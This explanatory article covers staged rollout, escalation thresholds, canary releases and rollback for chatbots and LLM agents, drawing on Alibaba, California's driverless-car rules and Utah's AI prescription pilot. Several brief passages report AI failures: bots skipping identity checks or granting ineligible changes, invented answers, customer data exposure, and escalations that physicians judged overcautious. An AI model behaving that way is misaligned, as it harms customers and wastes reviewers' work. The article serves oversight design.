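# Staged Deployment and Human Escalation in Automated Systems

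## What staged deployment and human escalation are

Staged deployment and human escalation are two controls that organisations place on automated systems to limit the harm from their mistakes. Staged deployment means widening a system's use step by step, with a decision before each step on whether to go on, hold or go back. Escalation means passing a case or a decision from the system to a person. Software companies use staged deployment to keep defects in a new version of a program from reaching every user at once. Contact centres, which answer a company's customers by phone, chat and email, use escalation wherever a machine gives the first reply. Many of these machines now use large language models (LLMs), programs that read and write ordinary text and can choose actions from written instructions.

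### One chatbot and 1,000 enquiries

A hypothetical online shop's contact centre receives 1,000 enquiries a day about matters such as late parcels, refunds and forgotten passwords. The shop buys a chatbot and introduces it in stages rather than connecting it to every enquiry on the first morning. It starts in shadow mode, in which the bot drafts replies to real enquiries while staff still answer all of them, and the shop compares the drafts with the staff's replies. The bot then goes live on 50 enquiries a day, all about delivery dates, and later on 200 a day of several kinds. Each step has a gate, a written condition that the bot must meet first, such as staff finding a wrong answer in fewer than two of every 100 sampled chats. If a serious fault appears, the shop carries out a rollback, a return to an earlier version or stage.

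Updates to the bot need the same care. In a canary release, the shop gives the new version a small share of live cases and compares it with the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, explains that some defects show up only with real traffic, because test environments never match the live service exactly and tests probably miss some scenarios.

A stage limits which kinds of cases the system handles, as well as how many. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* describes the plans of Furnished Finder, a rental listings company, for its AI assistant. The assistant can start with basic questions. The company is considering letting it read customers' accounts next, and later change them, for example by updating a listing's calendar. Each step adds value and risk. A wrong calendar entry might lose the owner a booking, which is worse than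 the nuisance of a wrong answer about the calendar.

When the Chinese company Alibaba tried an AI system on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024, it limited both the kinds of chats the AI could attempt and the number of customer service workers who had the system. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report that the AI could attempt only chats about standardised issues, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study. People handled the rest. The AI could attempt a standardised chat only if it was assigned to one of 302 workers, out of 647 in the trial. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba extended the system to all workers.

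### From arrival to closure

Suppose the shop has reached the 200-a-day stage, and a customer writes that the tracking page shows a parcel as delivered but it hasn't arrived. The enquiry is first sorted. If it is a type the bot isn't yet allowed to handle, or the bot has already received 200 enquiries that day, it goes straight to a member of staff. This is staging rather than escalation, because the bot never began the case.

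If the enquiry passes, the bot opens the case, looks up the order, asks a question or two, proposes a remedy and closes the conversation. The case can move from the bot to a person at five points between opening and closing.

**The system's confidence is low.** The bot estimates the probability that its reading of the message, or its reply, is right. If the estimate is below a set value, called the escalation threshold, the bot passes the case to a person. The shop can calculate this threshold from the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of a person's time. The method depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A bot that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will keep many cases it should pass on.

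**A rule forbids it to act.** IBM's *Connecting to a live agent* calls this planned escalation and suggests it for account breaches, data deletion requests, legal disputes, billing errors and health concerns. ("Live agent" is the trade's term for a human employee.) Such a rule applies however confident the bot is. For example, the shop may want a person to approve any replacement worth more than £100. Other rules depend on what the bot is able to do. The sample telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite for service bots, requires a transfer if and only if the request lies outside the bot's permitted actions. A case can also come under a rule after it has been sorted, as when the customer with the missing parcel goes on to dispute last month's bill.

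An automated system may escalate to a human when it has failed repeatedly. The sample instructions in Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent* set the limit at two attempts. IBM's equivalent trigger is a series of "I don't understand" replies.

**The customer asks for a person.** Designers disagree most about this case. A sample guideline in *CompliBench* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can spot breaches of contact-centre rules, calls for an immediate transfer. The policy of the fictional Rho-Bank in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) requires the bot to try to help first if the issue is within its abilities, and allows a transfer once the customer has asked four times. Both rules come from test materials, so they don't show how common either approach is. Customers in difficulty may not ask, so some systems treat other signs as a request. Twilio's list includes frustration. *Helping Customers in Distress*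 (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a bot, built at the British bank NatWest, that sorts fraud reports and directs the customer elsewhere if signs of vulnerability appear.

**A supervisor steps in.** Alibaba's workers could watch the AI's chats on a dedicated screen and take one over whenever they expected trouble. Since nobody can read every chat, two programs also monitored them. One checked for frustration in the customer's wording, the other for a change of subject, and either could force a transfer to a worker. After a transfer, the worker was responsible for finishing the chat.

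The handoff is the transfer itself, including the information passed on with the case. TechTarget says this information should include the transcript, the account history, the actions already taken, the reason for escalation, suggested next steps and any warnings about risk or policy. Commercial products do pass on the conversation or a summary of it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that, for Microsoft's, Intercom's and Salesforce's products, this does not establish that the person receiving the case has understood it.

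Giving the customer a phone number is a borderline case of escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into checkable programs, contains an unusually exact test. A reply counts as escalation if it transfers the customer to a person, opens a ticket that a person will handle, says that a person will get in touch, or links directly to a live chat with one. A phone number, an email address or a link to the help pages does not count, because the customer has to start again alone. This test is stricter than common usage. For example, NatWest's handoffs include guiding customers to a specialist team's direct phone line, which would not count as escalation under SCOPE's test if the bot only displays the number.

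### Counting how cases end

Fallback is the broader term for whatever takes over when the automated system does not finish a case, usually a person but sometimes an older menu system or a web form. It also covers failure of the whole system. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises operators to document manual procedures for when their AI agents cannot function, with clear triggers for starting them. Product manuals use the terms inconsistently. IBM uses "fallback escalation" for transfers after failure, low confidence or a customer's request, whereas Microsoft's *Agent business value metrics reference* lists "Escalate" and "Fallback" as separate events in a conversation.

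An invented day at the 200-a-day stage shows how far the common measures can diverge.

| What happened to the 200 enquiries that the bot began | Number |
|---|---|
| A person took over | 60 |
| The bot crashed, an old menu took over, and the customer left without a solution | 10 |
| The bot closed the case and had solved the problem | 100 |
| The bot closed the case and had not solved the problem | 30 |

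The escalation rate is the share of cases the bot starts that pass to a person, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. The fallback rate is the share that the bot does not finish itself. It is 35% because it also includes the ten crashes. The containment rate is the share that end without a person, whether or not anyone solves the problem, here 140 out of 200, or 70%. The resolution rate is the share in which the bot solves the problem, and it depends on the denominator. A vendor can truthfully report the same 100 successes as 71% of contained cases, 50% of cases started or 10% of the day's 1,000 enquiries.

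Containment is easy to measure because the software records whether a human agent joined the chat. It is harder to establish whether the customer got help. Microsoft counts a conversation as resolved if the user confirms it, or if the user does not respond and the system infers success. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, reports conversations that never reach a human agent, including those that ended with the bot's default reply to messages it does not understand. Its stricter category, "AI agent-handled", excludes those and any conversation with an attempted escalation, but Zendesk warns that it can still include customers who gave up or were unhappy with the outcome.

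A partial check is to count repeat contacts, where a customer returns about the same problem within a set period. Microsoft and Alibaba both use seven days. If 25 of the shop's 40 contained customers with unsolved problems write again within the week, the shop learns that its 70% figure overstated its success, but it learns nothing about the other 15, who took their business elsewhere.

### Why each control needs the other

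All five exits depend on someone or something noticing a problem, and many errors give no sign of one. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a proposal for keeping service bots within company policy, mentions bots that grant changes customers aren't eligible for or skip the identity check. Suppose the shop's bot has misread the returns policy and promises refunds on goods that are months past the return deadline. Its confidence is high, no rule blocks the promise, the first attempt succeeds and the customer is happy. A supervisor would catch the error only by happening to read that chat and check it against the policy.

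The size of the stage is the main protection against an error like that. In Google's example, a faulty release that fails 20% of requests produces an overall error rate of 1% when it receives 5% of traffic. For the shop, a 5% stage would mean 10 affected customers a day instead of 200, and 70 instead of 1,400 if the mistake takes a week to surface. Google assumes that detection takes about as long in either case, but it may take longer with the small stage, since 10 unusual refunds a day are easier to overlook than 200. Google recommends measuring the new version separately, because its errors barely show in the totals for the whole service.

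Staging does nothing for the ten, though. They meet the same bot, with the same fault, as they would have met at full scale. If the fault is one that the exits can catch, some of the ten will reach a person in time, and the two controls multiply:

customers harmed per day = enquiries × share in the stage × error rate × share of errors that escalation misses

With 1,000 enquiries, a 5% stage, a 20% error rate and an escalation process that misses 40% of errors, the formula gives 4 missed errors. It is crude, mainly because its terms can change together. Admitting a new kind of enquiry can raise both the error rate and the share of errors missed, because nobody has yet checked the bot's confidence on such enquiries. This is a good reason to treat a new kind of enquiry as a new stage, even if the volume stays the same.

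Staging also limits how many escalated cases staff must handle at first. If 30% of cases are escalated, staff receive 15 a day during a stage of 50 daily enquiries and 300 a day at full deployment. The small stage lets the shop check whether its escalation triggers work before staff face the larger queue.

### From enquiries to open-ended tasks

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a system in which the LLM controls the workflow, deciding what to do next and which tool to use. This definition excludes simple chatbots. Alibaba's system is an agent by this standard, although it follows standard procedures with preset actions and replies. Each task is still an enquiry from one customer about one problem, with a recognisable end.

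The shop's manager might instead ask an agent to find out why delivery complaints rose last month and fix the problem. The agent might read a thousand old chats, query the warehouse database, write a script to compare couriers, email one of them and change the delivery estimates on the website. This sequence of actions is called a trajectory. Nobody listed the actions in advance, so a list of forbidden topics covers less than it did for the chatbot. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can then trigger a pause. The calculations for each stage also become less reliable, because they assumed that one mistake harms one customer, while a single wrong delivery estimate reaches every visitor to the site.

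It is also not obvious when the task is over. Agent software typically runs in a loop until it meets an exit condition, such as a finished output, an error or a maximum number of turns, but meeting one of these does not mean the complaints will fall. Containment and resolution rates have no clear meaning for work like this.

Escalation also changes. Someone who takes over at the fortieth step needs more than a transcript. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that the agent hand over the original goal word for word, what it has tried, why it stopped, and a saved state from which it can resume. Often nobody needs to take over. An approval prompt instead asks a person to allow one specific action before the agent takes it. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) adds a smaller request, a single question in the middle of a task. For example, if a customer with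 two open orders mentions cancelling one, the agent asks a member of staff which one, and a default applies if no answer comes in time. The default needs as much thought as the question because it may determine the outcome when staff are busy.

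## How a rollout is divided into stages

A full rollout of a system like the shop's chatbot has six stages: shadow mode, drafts that a person sends, actions that a person approves, a small live share, a wider range of cases, and general use. Staff decide every case through the approval stage. After that, the bot acts alone, and each later stage gives it more cases or harder ones. Not every rollout needs all six stages. California's rules for driverless cars and Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals both leave some out.

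### What each stage can show

Mistakes do the least harm in shadow mode, because no customer sees them. The shop can run the bot on all 1,000 of a day's enquiries, including the difficult ones, and learn which kinds it misreads and how well calibrated its confidence is. When the bot's draft differs from the staff reply, though, the bot isn't always wrong. Doctronic, the American company behind the Utah trial, compared its AI system with clinicians on 500 remote urgent-care consultations. According to its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the top diagnoses matched in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. The study is the company's own, but if the shop scores its bot purely by agreement with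 staff, it will still count some staff errors against the bot.

Shadow mode shows little about how well the bot would lead a conversation, because after the first exchange the customer is answering the staff member's questions rather than the bot's. The gate to the next stage should test the error rate for each kind of enquiry separately, on cases that nobody has picked out as suitable, and someone should read the worst errors individually.

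Once staff start sending the drafts, the shop can see how customers react to them, and each edit records something a staff member thought was wrong. Edits are a rough measure, since staff rewrite good drafts for tone and send poor ones unchanged when the queue is long. To decide whether to move to the next stage, the shop should therefore have a second person check a sample of the drafts that were sent unchanged.

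At the approval stage, the bot prepares an action, such as a refund, and a person allows or refuses it. This exposes faults that don't appear when the bot only writes text, such as a refund that goes through twice or an address change on the wrong account. It doesn't show what would happen without the approver, who stops bad actions before they have consequences. The gate should include the number of actions that approvers refuse and the number that someone has to reverse later. It should also include tests of the bot's limits, for example by having staff pose as customers and ask for a refund above the permitted amount.

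The small live share is the first stage in which the bot's replies reach customers without going through a person. The shop finds out whether the bot escalates when it should and whether customers come back about the same problem. Fifty chats a day are too few to reveal rare failures or to strain the staff who take the escalated cases. Before increasing the share, the shop should check a sample of closed chats, including those that drew no complaint, wait out the seven-day window for repeat contacts, and rehearse a rollback.

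Widening the range of enquiries brings in cases that change type partway through, like a delivery question that turns into a refund dispute. Each new kind of enquiry can go back through shadow mode while the older kinds stay live. At this stage the gate has to apply to each kind separately, because an overall average can hide a high error rate in one of them. If 90% of chats are about deliveries, with 0.5% wrong answers, and 10% are about refunds, with 8% wrong, the overall rate is 1.25%. That would pass the shop's 2% limit, even though refunds alone would fail it.

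General use is the last stage, so there is no further gate to pass. It may be the first stage in which the shop sees seasonal peaks, very rare failures, or customers who have learned from each other how to get a refund out of the bot. The shop therefore needs standing conditions for returning to an earlier stage, and it has to keep sampling closed chats to know whether those conditions are met. Some organisations reach general use abruptly, as Alibaba did after its trial.

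### How many cases a gate needs

Passing a gate usually depends on the system's failure rate, and a short run without failures gives only a loose upper bound on that rate. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. After 300 cases without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

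| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 50 cases a day | Time at 500 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days | less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 days | 60 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | over 16 years | 600 days |

The small stage protects customers but produces evidence most slowly. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would then need about 4,700 cases to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, instead of the 3,000 needed with no failures.

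The shop's own gate requires fewer than two wrong answers in every 100 sampled chats, but a sample with one wrong answer is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4.7%. To show that the rate is below 2%, the shop could require 150 clean chats in a row, but a bot that errs only 1% of the time would pass just 22% of the time. A larger sample with some errors allowed works better. Allowing up to 12 wrong answers in 1,000 chats supports the same claim, and the 1% bot would pass about 79% of the time, though staff would have to read all 1,000 chats.

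Counting failure-free cases is impractical for rare and serious harms. Even at 500 cases a day, the shop would need 600 days without a failure to put an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate, and it will probably have replaced the bot by then. It has to rely instead on removing the bot's ability to take the dangerous action, trying to provoke the failure in tests, or permanently requiring a person to approve that action.

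### Why a passed gate may not predict the next stage

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the next cases will resemble the ones already counted. Staged rollouts break this assumption by design, because they start with easy cases, as the shop did with delivery dates. A bot that fails on 0.5% of delivery questions and 6% of refund disputes will look excellent while it handles only delivery questions. Once it handles equal numbers of both, the same bot will fail on 3.25% of cases. Doctronic's evidence has a similar gap, since diagnosing an urgent-care patient is a different task from renewing a prescription.

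The cases also have to be independent. If one page of the shop's help centre is out of date, the bot may give the same wrong answer in every chat that draws on that page, so 3,000 chats about the same 20 questions are weaker evidence than 3,000 varied ones.

Reviewers may miss some failures. If they catch only half, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. Other failures take time to surface. A customer may discover a refund to the wrong card only when the monthly statement arrives. If failures take up to 30 days to surface, the shop must wait another 30 days after collecting its 3,000 cases in six days before it can treat them as free of failures. Delays can be much longer in medicine. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Utah trial, warning that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months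 or years.

A gate tests one version of a system with one set of users. When a vendor updates the model behind the bot, the earlier count comes from software the shop no longer runs. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised this problem about the Utah trial, calling it "scope creep". She worries that once an organisation has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received.

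### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three steps: testing with a safety driver in the car, driverless testing, and commercial deployment. A manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles in each of the two testing phases, or 500,000 for heavy-duty vehicles. The legal blog Inside Global Tech puts the total before driverless commercial deployment at 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and 1,000,000 for a heavy one, of which 200,000 must be in California.

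The miles have to cover the car's whole operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions in which it is meant to drive itself. This guards against easy early cases, since a manufacturer can't gather its miles only on quiet suburban streets and then open a service downtown. But the mileage rule doesn't specify how many miles must come from the harder parts of the domain.

The California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require an applicant to report its collisions and hard-braking events from the previous year. The applicant must describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. This covers the vehicle's software, its cybersecurity and how the company operates it, among other things. The DMV may consult outside experts in its review. The application requirements set a minimum number of miles but no maximum number of collisions,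 so the decision depends partly on judgement.

It would be hard to base the gate on mileage alone. If a car drives the 50,000 miles required for a phase without a certain kind of failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate of that failure below about 1 in 17,000 miles. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without one, or 6,000 times the phase requirement. Test driving 50,000 miles can expose frequent faults, but the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case for rare and deadly ones.

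A permit holder that wants to change the conditions of its permit must test for another 25,000 miles, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit an updated safety case. Inside Global Tech lists seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, including a different level of automation and different days of operation. The new mileage is half the original requirement, so a manufacturer's record reduces the testing it must do under the new conditions but doesn't replace it.

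The new rules also let the DMV partly reverse a rollout without withdrawing the company's permit. It can limit the company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah's legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and authorized it to temporarily waive specific regulations so that companies can test AI systems under supervision. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, Doctronic's system may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. The pilot began in January 2026 and has three phases.

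| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients across all drugs. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so the reported rule would have required at least 2,250 reviews. Becker's reports that 190 drugs are permitted, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average little more than one patient per drug.

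Even 250 patients without a serious error would show only that such errors affect fewer than 1.2% of patients. Adding 1,000 cases from phase two without a serious error would lower that limit to 0.24%. In phase three, the sample can easily miss uncommon faults. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and got ten of them wrong, a 5% sample would include at least one of the ten in about 40% of months, and a 10% sample in about 65%.

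The agreement names what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and, later, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, but it sets no thresholds for moving to the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) requires the system to demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins, which leaves officials to decide what counts as consistent. Officials can consider how serious a disagreement was, which a fixed threshold can't account for, but without a threshold they are open to pressure from people who want the project to continue.

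That letter was a reply to the medical board, 11 of whose 14 members had asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every refill needs clinical judgement and that the state should have consulted them beforehand. The officials refused on the grounds that a physician was already reviewing every decision. This is a good defence of phase one, but it applies much less to phases two and three, when the patient may have the medicine before any physician sees the case, and the board was worried about unsupervised renewal.

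About three months into the pilot, which was still in phase one, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely.

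TechTarget reports that after five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, or about 6.5% of all cases, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations, or almost 9% of all cases, overcautious.

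These numbers are useful for deciding on phase two because they estimate what would have gone out without review. They don't show how many patients would have been harmed, since a missing test result often turns out to be normal. Physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they too could miss a question it had failed to ask. Meanwhile, the state has admitted other systems, and by October 2026 its experiment included pilots by four companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

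### Canary releases and rollback

After a system reaches general use, most changes to it are new versions rather than new stages. For a canary release, the shop randomly assigns customers to the old or new version and runs both at once, so that a courier strike or a busy Monday affects both equally. Each customer stays with one version throughout. The shop decides beforehand which measures to compare and what result will trigger a rollback, because people who have just built a new version can easily explain away poor early results.

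Large faults show up quickly. If a canary receives 50 chats a day and a defect raises the failure rate from 2% to 20%, staff will see about ten failures on the first day instead of one. Small differences take far longer. The usual formula for the number of cases in each arm, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

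For failure rates of 3% and 2%, this gives about 3,800 cases in each arm. With 1,000 chats a day split equally, the comparison takes about eight days. With a 5% canary, the old version's rate is known so precisely that the new one needs only about 2,400 cases, but collecting them at 50 a day takes 47 days. The shop can start at 5% to catch gross defects, then move to an equal split to measure smaller differences. If staff check the figures daily and stop at the first significant difference, they will raise more false alarms than the formula allows for, so repeated checks need a stricter threshold.

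Rolling back software can be easy if the shop keeps the old version running, makes sure both versions can read the same customer records, and gives someone the authority to switch back without calling a meeting. Returning to an earlier stage is harder because it needs people. If the bot has been taking 200 enquiries a day and the shop has since let go the staff who used to answer them, nobody is left to take over that work.

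Switching versions also doesn't undo what the faulty version did. The shop can correct a wrong calendar entry or delivery estimate, though some customers will already have acted on it. It may be able to recover a mistaken refund. It can't unsend an email or take back a customer's address once a stranger has read it. In Utah, the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, but a patient with a wrongly renewed prescription may still have up to 90 days of medicine at home. Protection against such errors has to come before the action, through a small stage or a person's approval. This matters even more for AI agents, which can take many such actions in a single task.

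Rollbacks of customer-facing AI seem to be common. In a 2026 survey of 2,527 business decision-makers in ten countries, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back an AI agent that communicates with customers. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* notes that Sinch, which sells cloud communications services, commissioned the survey. Sinch's product chief used the results to argue that communications infrastructure should provide more of the safety systems that customers now build themselves. Carey (2026), in *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*, also labels the findings vendor research.

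It is also unclear which companies the 74% covers. Sinch (2026) gives it as a share of organisations that had deployed such agents, but the press reports apply it to companies in general. Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) reports that 62% of companies have agents in production. If the 74% is a share of those companies, about 46% of all companies surveyed reported rollbacks.

The most common reason was exposure of customers' personal data (31%), followed by invented answers (22%) and a lack of auditable records (16%). Rollback can stop further data exposure but cannot reverse exposure that has already happened.

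Among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature, the figure rose to 81%. Sinch's explanation, that better monitoring finds failures sooner, is plausible, but these companies may also have deployed more agents or run them for longer. The headline figure also doesn't distinguish between a canary that a company withdrew after an afternoon of problems, which is how staged deployment is supposed to work, and a service that it closed after months of leaking data.

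## How the threshold for handing a case to a person is set

An organisation that can estimate the cost of a person's time and of its system's mistakes can calculate the escalation threshold with simple algebra. But the calculation depends on the system's confidence, which is often badly calibrated.

### The cost rule

Suppose a retailer uses a bot to decide refund requests. A staff review costs $5, and a wrong decision costs $50 on average. If the bot has a probability *p* of being right, acting on its decision costs an average of (1 − *p*) × $50. At *p* = 0.80 that is $10, more than the cost of a review, so the bot should pass the request to a person, but at *p* = 0.95 it is only $2.50, so the bot should act. The threshold is *p* = 0.90, where both options cost $5.

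In general, if a review costs *r* and a wrong action costs *w*, escalation is cheaper when *r* < (1 − *p*) × *w*. Rearranging this gives the rule:

escalate if *p* < 1 − *r*/*w*

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if *p* is accurate.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrong action costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75, and if it costs 100 times as much, the threshold is 0.99. If a wrong action costs less than a review, the threshold falls below zero and the bot should never escalate. The retailer therefore needs different thresholds for different kinds of request. A wrong answer about opening hours might cost it $6 in goodwill, and the bot could then answer even with only 20% confidence, although a sensible designer would have it say that the answer is uncertain.

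The cost of a review is fairly easy to work out from wages and handling times. It should also include the cost of making the customer wait, which depends on how many staff are free. The cost of a wrong action is harder to estimate because a few errors may account for much of it. If one error in 1,000 leads to a $20,000 legal claim, those claims add $20 to the average cost of an error. A retailer that left them out would use an average of $50 instead of $70 and set its threshold at 0.90 instead of 0.93.

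Very high thresholds are also hard to apply. If a wrong action costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the bot should act only when it is at least 99.9% likely to be right. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that it is this reliable would take about 3,000 checked cases without an error, so always requiring a person's approval is safer for such actions.

Some decisions can go wrong in two ways, with different costs. Suppose paying a refund that isn't due costs the retailer $50, but refusing one that is due costs $100, because the customer may never come back. The bot should then pay if the refund is at least 90% likely to be due, refuse if it is less than 5% likely to be due, and pass everything in between to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe a system with two such cut-offs in *Predict Responsibly*, and note that a company can add them to an existing model without retraining it.

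### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far the person has always been right. Suppose instead that reviewers get 4% of requests wrong. Escalating then costs $5 for the review plus 4% of $50 for the reviewer's errors, or $7 in total. The bot should escalate only if acting would cost more than $7, which puts the threshold at 0.86:

escalate if *p* < 1 − *e* − *r*/*w*

Here *e* is the reviewer's error rate. The bot now decides requests between 0.86 and 0.90 itself, because a reviewer would also get some of them wrong and would cost $5 per request.

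The staff error rate, 4% in this example, has to be measured on the requests that the bot would pass on. These are probably harder than average, and staff who get 4% of all requests wrong might get 15% of these wrong. The threshold would then be 0.75. A retailer that used the overall rate would send staff many requests that the bot could have settled at lower cost.

### When the system's confidence is wrong

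The rule is based on the true probability that the bot is right, but the bot has only an estimate. Suppose its estimate is always 0.10 too high. The bot acts when the estimate reaches 0.86, when the true probability is only 0.76. It handles requests with a true probability between 0.76 and 0.86 that it should pass to a person. A request at 0.80 costs the retailer $10 on average instead of $7. If the requests in this range are spread evenly, each costs the retailer an average of $2.50 extra.

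Underconfidence wastes money too. A bot whose estimate is 0.10 too low escalates every request whose true probability is below 0.96. On a request at 0.94, the retailer pays $7 to avoid an expected loss of $3. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

If the bias were constant, the retailer could correct for it by raising the bot's cut-off from 0.86 to 0.96. More often, a system is overconfident about some kinds of case and underconfident about others, so a single correction can make matters worse. The retailer can check whether the bias is constant by grouping past decisions by type and by the bot's confidence score, then counting how many in each group were right.

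A bot's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which requests to hand to a person. Suppose one bot is right on 90% of requests and reports 90% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold will hand over either all of its requests or none. A second bot reports 100% confidence on four-fifths of requests and gets them all right, and reports 50% on the rest and gets half of them right. It is also perfectly calibrated and right 90% of the time, but the retailer can avoid all its errors by handing over the one request in five with 50% confidence.

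Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, recommends measuring such estimates by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The first bot scores 0.09 and the second 0.05, so the Brier score shows a difference that a calibration check misses.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

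The cost rule is much older than LLMs. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the research to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of cases it rejects. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, and Chow's reject option lets it decline to answer. If a rejection costs *c* and an error costs 1, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. For the retailer, *c* is $5/$50, or 0.10, which gives the same threshold of 0.90.

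A fixed penalty for rejection does not account for how accurate the person receiving the case is. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, and reports low confidence on them. A reject option would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The doctor may also be so good at recognising some other illness that the model should hand over those cases even when its confidence is fairly high.

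Madras and colleagues call their alternative learning to defer. The system uses past cases to learn where it and the person each tend to be right. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which the person does equally well on everything. They also apply the idea to fairness, arguing that if a decision-maker is biased against a group, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases. In their experiments, learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, less biased, or both. The experiments used partly artificial data and simulated decision-makers, so they show that the method can adjust for a reviewer's known weaknesses, but not how easily a company could learn the weaknesses of its own staff.

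Mozannar and Sontag prove that, if consulting a person is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. They also allow for a consultation fee, which makes the threshold the person's accuracy on the case minus *r*/*w*. The retailer's threshold of 0.86 is based on staff being right 96% of the time on every kind of request. If they are right 99% of the time about photographs of damaged goods, the threshold for those requests is 0.89. If they are right only 90% of the time when calculating partial refunds, it is 0.80.

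One way to apply this rule is to train the model first, estimate its accuracy and the reviewer's separately, and compare the two on each case. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail because a simple model trained alone is fitted for moderate accuracy on all the cases, including those a person will decide. Training the model and the deferral rule together can make the model more accurate on the cases it decides, because it no longer has to fit the others.

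Their training method treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give. For each past case, the model's penalty is:

−log(probability it gave to the correct answer) − *m* × log(probability it gave to deferring)

Here *m* is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not, so deferring on cases like those the person got wrong does not reduce the penalty. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this penalty leads to the best possible rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) notes a gap in this guarantee that other researchers had found in 2023. When the choice of models is limited, the method can miss a perfect solution even if one is available.

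Training also needs past cases with both the person's decision and the correct answer. Shadow mode provides the decisions, but someone still has to establish the correct answers. If the retailer treats the staff decisions as correct, the data will contain no staff errors to learn from.

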